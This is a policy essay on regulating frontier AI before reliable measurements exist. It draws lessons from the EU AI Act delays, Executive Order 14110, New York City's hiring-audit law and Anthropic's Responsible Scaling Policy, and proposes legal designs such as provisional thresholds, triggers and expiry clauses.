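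A cap on tonnes of carbon dioxide limits what causes the harm, whereas a cap on training compute would limit only a rough proxy for it. A compute cap would also be harder to verify. Auditors can inspect physical fuel stocks and fuel bills, but governments still have no independent technical way to check a developer's compute count.

The carbon trial also had the advantage that plants last for decades. Most of those that reported in 2005 were still running in 2008, so their old figures were a reasonable guide to the next cap. After a three-year trial for frontier AI, developers might have replaced every model that the data described. A loose limit on models that help people make biological weapons could also allow harm that no later rule would undo, whereas a government can make up for some of the excess emissions from a loose three-year carbon cap by tightening the next one. The European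 example therefore supports early reporting duties for AI much better than it supports experimental limits.

Incident records are more like swaps. Each incident is different, several governments want reports, and no rule yet requires them to use the same form. California, New York and the EU could each receive a report of the same event and have no easy way to tell that the reports describe the same thing. It would be easy to introduce a shared reference number for each incident now, and the CFTC's experience suggests that waiting would make this much harder.

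However, the CFTC had to process millions of messages, whereas an incident office for a handful of frontier developers may receive few enough reports for its staff to read them all. A written account with no standard fields is nearly useless for a swap but can be the most valuable part of an incident report, because a new kind of failure may not fit any box on the form. AI regulators can therefore use a looser format at first, at least until they start to count minor events involving agents. They also have a problem of definition that the CFTC did not. Dealers knew what a swap was and sent far too much data, while California defined an incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack did not count.

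Neither case has an equivalent of the evaluation baseline. Plants and dealers report things that have already happened, and an auditor can compare the reports with fuel bills or signed contracts. An evaluation estimates what people could do with a model in the future. Even if developers submitted all their test results in the same format and an outside verifier approved them, regulators would still need a baseline to compare them with.

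## AI rules that came before their measurements

Some AI rules also began before anyone could measure what they depended on, and four of them are old enough to have a track record. The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. President Trump revoked an executive order that required developers to report large training runs. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy after finding that tests could not clearly show whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds. New York City's law on hiring software is still in force, but nobody knows how many employers comply.

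Supporters of measuring first could cite all four rules as failures, but a rule can also fail because of an election, a small budget or a regulator that doesn't look for violations. One way to check whether the missing measurement was to blame is to ask whether events would have gone differently if it had existed from the start.

### Europe's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. The duties for these systems do not depend on compute thresholds, so they apply to a bank's credit-scoring software however little computation went into it.

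The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before the company can show that the software is accurate enough, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct ranking, how to test for it and how many errors are acceptable. The Act leaves most of this detail to technical standards. Companies don't have to follow the official European standards, but regulators presume that a system meeting them also meets the matching legal requirements.

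These standards did not exist when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most high-risk duties were due to begin two years later. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. These were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company could therefore be unsure both whether the law covered its product and how to comply.

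In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason was to give companies the necessary standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, which was six days before the original start date.

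| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Some of the government's own systems have even longer to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists 31 December 2030 as the deadline for AI components of certain large EU databases.

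The Omnibus delayed some deadlines but also added new prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says these bans begin on 2 December 2026. So the EU could still act quickly where a rule did not depend on the missing standards.

Critics of the delay think business lobbying drove it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause, and four months later the Commission proposed a shorter one. The timing fits the critics' view, but it also fits the official explanation, because the companies complained that the rules were unclear, partly because standards and guidelines were late. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes one change to lobbying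 by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, but that change exempted AI in machinery from overlapping rules and had nothing to do with the new dates.

The missing standards created a problem for the EU, but they don't fully explain why it postponed most of the high-risk duties together. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late. The EU could also have kept the original start date for the duties that need the least technical detail, such as keeping documentation. Postponing most of the duties together was closer to what the companies had asked for.

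The new dates are also fixed. The duties for hiring software will begin in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, so the EU may have to make the same choice again.

### The American reporting order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. The order relied mainly on training compute, which could already be counted well enough for a reporting requirement. The threshold was temporary, to be used until Commerce wrote a better technical definition.

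Safety tests were harder to report because there was no standard way to run them. The order asked NIST to write guidance, and until that was ready, companies had to report the results of certain tests they had already run, including any on biological weapons. Commerce would have struggled to compare these results, much as the CFTC struggled with swaps, but it would at least have learned which tests developers were running.

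In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had run a pilot survey earlier that year but did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the rule was final.

The main loss was the series of reports that would have followed. After a year or two, Commerce could have used them to see how quickly training runs were growing and whether developers counted compute the same way. SB 53 later adopted the same threshold, but it does not replace a regular federal survey of training runs.

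Missing data had little to do with the revocation. In July 2024, two months before Commerce published its proposed rule, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation. The party did not cite the difficulty of counting compute.

### Tasks without money

The order also gave new work to the bodies that were supposed to develop better measurements. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, use drinking water to show how much work developing measurements takes. To keep water safe, a government has to know what might make it unsafe, how to test for each hazard and what results are acceptable. Researchers and engineers needed decades to work this out, and the US Environmental Protection Agency now lists each contaminant with a detection method and an acceptable concentration.

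AI had nothing like this. NIST's risk framework of early 2023 broke trustworthiness into eleven adjectives, such as "safe" and "explainable", and a companion guide linked to dozens of ways to build and test systems. But a government department buying software had no established standard for which method to use or what result was good enough. Burtell and Toner compare this to a water safety website that links to different brands of test kit.

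Congress did not fund the missing measurement work. According to Burtell and Toner, neither the executive order nor the new AI Safety Institute inside NIST came with new funding. A National Academies study had already found leaks and power cuts in NIST's buildings, which the agency could not afford to maintain properly. Senators had proposed $10 million for the institute, while Britain had promised its own institute the equivalent of about $125 million a year.

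More money would not have solved every problem. Burtell and Toner say that some remain open despite years of research, such as how to make sure that a self-driving car tested in fair weather will work in a rainstorm. But anyone who advises governments to wait for better measurements has to assume that somebody is paying for them in the meantime, and the American government assigned the work but provided almost none of the money.

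### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a rule can have problems even when the measurement it relies on is simple. The city enacted it in December 2021, and the rules took effect on 5 July 2023 (DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023)). An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must pay an independent auditor to check the software for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software.

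The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it recommends 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is:

0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination worth investigating. Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the result, not to reach 0.8 or any other figure, so it is a process rule that uses a well-established measure.

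The city lacked a record of which employers the law covered. The law applies only to software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60% of its decision on a program's score and 40% on an interview therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same program but reverses the weights does not. Only the employer knows the weights, and the city keeps no central register of tools or audits.

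*Null Compliance* (2024) tried to measure what employers were doing a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

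These figures are not enough to calculate the compliance rate. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered software, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

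The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers could not verify. One employer said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York to comply with the law. If many others did the same, the law changed behaviour in a way that counting audits would not show.

The study's limits could have lowered the count. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Most of the companies came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and companies that mainly hire for other kinds of work may behave differently.

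The published audits were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining would be rational, because the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The auditors' remarks are only impressions, but they fit the published figures. If they are right, the published audits are a biased sample, and a legislature that relied on them would underestimate discrimination.

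The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the city told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

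The department took the names of all 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and a civil liberties group, so it checked only employers that had complied at least in part. It would learn of an employer that published nothing only through a complaint, and candidates cannot easily complain about software they don't know exists.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had no list of covered employers and was not receiving most complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative,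 but according to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the department was free to enforce proactively and rarely did so. Their firm advises employers on these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but the figures they report come from the comptroller.

Better statistics on bias would have done little to make Local Law 144 work. Better enforcement would have helped somewhat, as the 17 potential problems show. But even a well-funded department would have struggled to find employers that quietly decided the law did not apply to them, unless the city had also required them to register their software and explain why they were exempt.

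### Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy has since influenced law. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks and that these frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. If a model reached one, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place, and the company implied that it would pause development if it could not. The safeguards came in levels, with ASL-2 for all of the company's early models and ASL-3 next. Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

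This only works if a test can show when a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic had trouble with its tests from the start. The first version of the policy called for a buffer, so that the company would be warned while a model was still well short of the threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic (2026) keeps this admission on its page of policy updates, along with a note that some tests had omitted basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability.

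In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter level unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold for it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the safeguards included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that store the model's weights. Because the weights take up so much space, these limits give security staff time to notice a theft.

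This was a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, because the uncertainty led to more protection. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment, although a commenter asked whether it had technically broken one.

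Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after the release, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer trials ended.

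Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the implied promise to pause. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but turned several stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic will now adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on overall risk.

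Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the higher safeguards alone. Karnofsky emphasises flaws in the original design, including the incentives it created. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure them against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years. Williams and Freund point out that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

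Competition explains Anthropic's dropped promise better than poor tests do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A perfect test would have removed the ambiguity but not the pressure to keep up with competitors. It might even have caused the crisis sooner, because a clear result would have forced Anthropic either to pause or to break its policy openly.

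Poor tests still played a part. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too, but it could hardly convince them with a result it was unsure about.

Critics see the rewrite mainly as a broken promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

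Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote to Anthropic's old policy. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The promise to pause was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

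The new thresholds have also needed correcting. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applied to a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April, then revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. By July the policy had reached version 3.4. Few legislatures could correct a definition that quickly. But a company can also weaken a threshold within weeks, and a legislature would at least have to do that in public.

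### Would better measurements have changed the outcome?

| Rule | What was missing | Likely main cause of the outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Technical standards and guidelines | Late standards, probably with business pressure | Moderate |
| Executive Order 14110 | A standard way to run safety tests | A new president | Strong |
| Local Law 144 | A record of which employers it covered | Employers' discretion and weak enforcement | Strong on why compliance is hard to see, weak on how many employers break the law |
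| Anthropic's policy | Tests that could place a model above or below a threshold | Competition and the cost of higher safeguards, made worse by unclear tests | Moderate, and mostly from the company itself |

The EU's timetable is the best evidence for measuring before regulating. If the standards had been ready in 2025, companies might still have asked for a delay, but the Commission would have lacked its main public reason for granting one and probably would not have done so. The missing standards alone do not explain the delay's length or scope.

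Better measurements would almost certainly not have saved the American order. In New York, the law itself could have created the missing record, so the case supports designing the duty better more than imposing it later. Anthropic's case is harder to judge because outsiders know its reasoning largely from people who defended the change. However, the company described the problem with its tests in 2024 and 2025, before it had a rewrite to justify, which makes that part of its account more credible.

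All four of these rules also ran into trouble, so they cannot show how often early rules fail. The American order is also a problem for supporters of regulating in parallel, who expect light reporting duties to survive because they impose little burden. It was the only one of the four rules to disappear completely.

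## Tying each duty to the measurement it needs

The EU set a fixed start date for its high-risk duties and had to postpone it when the standards were late. Legislatures can avoid such last-minute changes by deciding in advance what happens if a measurement is late or wrong. Several legal designs do this, and each can fail in a different way.

### Formats before reports

Before the first report is due, a regulator can publish a form with fixed fields, fixed units and a shared reference number for each incident, so that officials can combine reports from different companies. American swap dealers had no such form, and fixing the problem took almost ten years.

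New York opened its portal for frontier developers on 10 November 2026, about seven weeks before its reporting law takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Nothing yet makes New York's reports match California's. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. Officials would still have to agree on which fields the reports should contain.

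The incident form should combine a short list of required fields with a free written account, because fixed fields may not cover a new kind of failure. The regulator also needs a deadline for finishing the form, or it could spend years perfecting it without collecting any reports.

### Provisional thresholds

A provisional threshold is a rough number written into law now, which somebody must revisit on a set date. This helps when a number that was sensible at first starts to cover the wrong models a few years later.

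SB 53 has a review clause of this kind. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including federal and international thresholds and public comments. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify.

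No single measure meets all these aims. Developers can estimate compute before training, but outsiders cannot yet verify it. A test of a model's abilities might track danger more closely, but nobody can run it before the model exists. Revenue is easy to verify but does not measure any property of the model.

The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update its main definition by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, but amendments replaced it with the yearly recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators can reasonably want to decide whom a law covers, but they may be slow. If training compute kept growing at its recent pace and a revision took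 two years, the leading models would be using 16 to 25 times as much compute by the time the new threshold took effect.

The review is also meant only to keep the definitions focused on the frontier. Yet California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its own findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The review leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which has caused more trouble so far than the definitions it covers.

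The EU can change its threshold without a new law, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. A legislature could write one, for example by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest registered training run. The threshold would then rise as the largest run grew, without a vote. But a single enormous run by one company could raise it enough to exempt most of that company's competitors from the law.

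### Trials that end cleanly

A legislature can also run a rule for a trial period and cancel its results at the end. Europe did this with its first carbon allowances so that the surplus could not loosen the next cap. An AI regulator could do the same with safety clearances, requiring any model that passed during the trial to pass again under the permanent rule.

Companies have less reason to make an effort as a duty nears its end, as Europe found when its carbon allowances became worthless. Some decisions also can't be undone. If a faulty test clears a dangerous open-weight model for release, the regulator can later cancel the clearance, but nobody can recall the model.

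A grace period on fines is a milder kind of trial, in which companies must comply from the start but the regulator does not fine them at first. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake on an unfamiliar form. If the grace period also protects companies that file nothing, the regulator may lose the early data it needs to improve the rule.

### Start dates that depend on a standard

Under a conditional start date, a duty begins a set time after somebody publishes a standard. This spares companies from having to meet an undefined requirement, but it also lets whoever controls the standard decide when the duty begins.

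Suppose an audit duty would cost a company $10 million a year, and its engineers sit on the committee that writes the audit standard. Every six months of argument over the draft saves the company $5 million, even if the engineers' objections are sincere. A government that dislikes the duty can also stall by not funding the standards body.

A fixed date with a fallback method takes away most of this power. The duty begins on that date, and companies use a cruder method until the standard is ready. The fallback should be slightly harsher than the expected standard, so that companies want the standard finished. The American acid rain law similarly treated plants with missing data as if they had no pollution controls. In compute accounting, a law could require developers to count all their synthetic data until regulators agreed on what to leave out.

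The fallback may be so crude that it does harm, or it may become permanent because people get used to it. Legislators can also abandon the date, which is easy when the duty is several years away and nobody relies on it yet. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

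### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger brings a duty into force once a measured result or event occurs. In AI policy, people often call this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place. Transformer credits METR, the UK government, Holden Karnofsky and others with developing the idea.

In Karnofsky's example, the trigger is a model that can replace an expert adviser on producing chemical or biological weapons. The developer could offer the model to the public only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

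People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on this rule. Developers will have to pay only for a plan and regular tests unless the ability appears, in which case the government will not have to spend two years passing a law.

Companies could make these commitments voluntarily, or governments could write them into law. The Transformer essay argues for a mix of the two, in which the law requires companies to write their own commitments and keep them, because nobody yet knows enough to fix the details in a statute. SB 53 largely follows this approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework that defines their own danger thresholds, and they must comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't dictate how strict the thresholds must be, so a developer could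 still raise one shortly before its next model reached it, as long as it explained why.

If-then commitments fail if nobody can measure the trigger. Suppose a release limit applies only when a trial finds a statistically significant rise in novices' success. A trial as small as the 2025 biology trial would miss almost two-thirds of the models that doubled the odds of success.

The law has to specify what happens after an unclear test result. If the developer may go ahead, it has little reason to pay for a better test. If it must add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, it has a reason to resolve the doubt, but it may have to pay for those safeguards for a long time even if the model is harmless.

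A trigger also shortens only the time a government takes to respond to a change, not the time it takes to see it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about robots that run on general AI models, separates these two delays. If incident reports arrive a year late, a trigger based on them will be a year late too. Liu counts a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or provides money or practical support, so an expression of concern does not count. A legislature could meet this test by naming the official who must act and the number of days allowed.

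### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a mistaken rule is less likely to survive through inaction. But a useful rule can lapse because the legislature is busy or divided, and companies may put off expensive compliance, hoping the rule will lapse.

Expiry dates suit release limits better than reporting duties. If both ended on the same day, the reports would stop just as legislators needed them. A legislature could let a limit expire after two years, keep the reporting duties in force, and require the regulator to publish an assessment a few months before the vote on renewing the limit.

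### What each duty needs

| Duty | Least measurement it needs | Does it exist in December 2026? | What can stand in for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A rough compute estimate | Yes, from developers themselves | An estimate with its method and assumptions |
| Incident reporting | A definition and a form | Partly; present definitions are narrow or differ between governments | A short notice of any serious harm or unauthorised access |
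| Published safety frameworks | A way to decide who must publish | Yes | The registration threshold |
| Outside audits | Criteria for passing, and independent auditors | Partly; California has passed laws to set standards and register auditors | A check that the developer follows its own framework |
| Release limits | A test and baseline that can place a model above or below a danger line | Not reliably for the most serious risks | Temporary safeguards when a test is unclear |
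| International verification | A way to check foreign training runs without trusting the developer | No | Inspections, coarse monitoring of electricity use and, later, chip registries |

Registration could produce more useful data than it does now. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memo recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and any exemptions they rely on. If the state collected these memos, it would know why companies considered themselves exempt. New York City never learned this about employers under its hiring law.

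Outside audits can start sooner if they only check whether a developer follows its published framework, which an auditor can do by reading documents and interviewing staff. Whether the framework makes the model safe is much harder to judge, because that depends on the same tests and baselines as a release limit. Illinois appears to have chosen the narrower check. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Illinois law requires "independent safety compliance audits". However, a developer with a weak framework could easily pass such an audit.

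California is trying to create a supply of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent audits and another that creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

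### The orders that governments have chosen

California began with reports, and its main duties took effect in January 2026. The first official results, due a year later, include the incident summary, the review of definitions and an anonymised report from the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the section requiring the attorney general's report.

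California considered stricter rules before it had these results. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that the state published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency response. The first incident summary was still six weeks away. The recommendations are not law, and the Hugging Face attack had already provided much public evidence. Still, a supporter of measuring first could object that the state was designing its next rules before it had published anything from its own reporting system.

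New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same compute threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that it has. This is clearer than California's deadline, which starts when a developer "discovers" the incident, and it means a company cannot avoid reporting by putting off a formal conclusion. But New York uses California's definition of an incident, so it will receive faster reports of the same few kinds of event.

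New York has also given its regulator some room to fill in details. The State Senate's bill text for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority, and Department of Financial Services guidance sets quarterly deadlines for developers' summaries of risks from internal use. Infobae reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. The state is therefore paying for measurement at about the time its duties begin, which the federal government failed to do in 2023.

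Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, so its compliance audits will come after California's reports but before several years of incident data are available. This timing is reasonable if auditors only check whether companies keep their promises.

South Korea, Japan and India have taken a gentler approach to introducing AI oversight. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to gather information, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and offer guidance, but it sets no penalties. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, India proposed a national database of AI incidents and concluded that it did not yet need a separate AI law.

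India's plan is the closest of these to measuring first. If reporting to its database is voluntary, officials will not know how many incidents they are missing. Japan can ask companies questions, but a company that refuses to answer risks little except embarrassment. South Korea should learn more in its first year because its duties are binding, provided that companies comply during the grace period.

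### A timetable for a regulator with no data

Suppose a country has no register of models, no incident record and no evaluators. Its legislature wants to limit the release of models that substantially help novices make biological weapons. An invented timetable for its regulator might look like this:

| Planned start | Duty | Earlier if | Later if | If the measurement never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
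| Month 0 | Registration and incident notices | – | – | Developers' estimates and written accounts remain the record |
| Month 6 | Published safety frameworks, with figures on how much developers' agents are used | A serious incident shows that a developer had no plan: month 3 | Nobody agrees on how to count use: the figures wait until month 12, but the frameworks do not | The regulator publishes incident totals without rates |
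| Month 12 | Outside audits of whether developers follow their frameworks | Journalists uncover an incident that a developer failed to report: its audit starts at once | Fewer than three independent auditors have registered: month 18, with no further delay | The regulator's own staff audit the largest developers |
| Month 24 | Release limit | A biology trial finishes early and meets the trigger: month 18 | The trial is unclear: temporary safeguards apply until a second trial | Temporary safeguards begin at month 24 and expire at month 36 unless the legislature renews them |

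The regulator has to start the biology trial at month 0 because it is the slowest part. The regulator recruits 500 novices and gives 250 of them a leading model and the internet, and the other 250 only the internet. Suppose 16 people in the internet-only group complete the tasks, or 6.4%, which is close to the rate in the 2025 trial.

The law imposes a release limit if the model at least doubles the success rate and the 95% confidence interval excludes no effect. It clears the model if the interval excludes a doubling. By the standard formula for such an interval, the possible results are:

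| Successes among the 250 people with the model | Ratio to the internet group | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 1 or less | No limit |
| 17 to 31 | 1.06 to 1.94 | Temporary safeguards and a second trial |
| 32 or more | 2 or more | Release limit |

The range of unclear results is wide, even though this trial has more than three times as many participants as the 2025 trial. If the model group had one more success than the internet group, the regulator could not rule out a doubling. The rule for unclear results may therefore matter more in practice than the release limit. Here the temporary safeguards would be filters on dangerous biological questions and stronger protection for the model's weights.

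By month 24, developers will probably have replaced the model in the trial. If that model met the trigger, the limit would also cover newer models that scored at least as high on quick biology tests. If the regulator cleared it, the clearance would cover only models that scored no higher than it did.

The trial might also never finish, perhaps because a new government cut its funding. The safeguards would then still begin for any model whose developer could not show, with the quick tests available, that it was far below the danger line. Some harmless models would be under safeguards for a year. But developers would have a reason to help finish the trial, and the safeguards would end unless legislators renewed them.

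### Hardware that does not exist yet

The timetable doesn't require chips that count their own operations. Ansari warns governments not to pass laws that assume unproven hardware already exists, because nobody could enforce them and regulators would lose credibility. Ansari wants governments to fund research on the hardware and, in the meantime, base domestic rules on tools that are ready or nearly ready, such as cloud billing records and identity checks on customers.

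The research is somewhat urgent because governments can demand changes to advanced chips fairly easily while only a few companies make them. Ansari estimates that this could become harder by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. If work on on-chip meters started in January 2027, current estimates suggest that they would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, which might be too late. These dates are rough, and the readiness ratings behind them are one author's reading of published work.

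A legislature could require the meters in new chips two years after independent testers had tried and failed to tamper with a working design. Chip companies would know that demand was coming, and no duty would depend on a device that nobody had built. A company that disliked the idea could refuse to build a prototype, so the government would probably have to pay for one.
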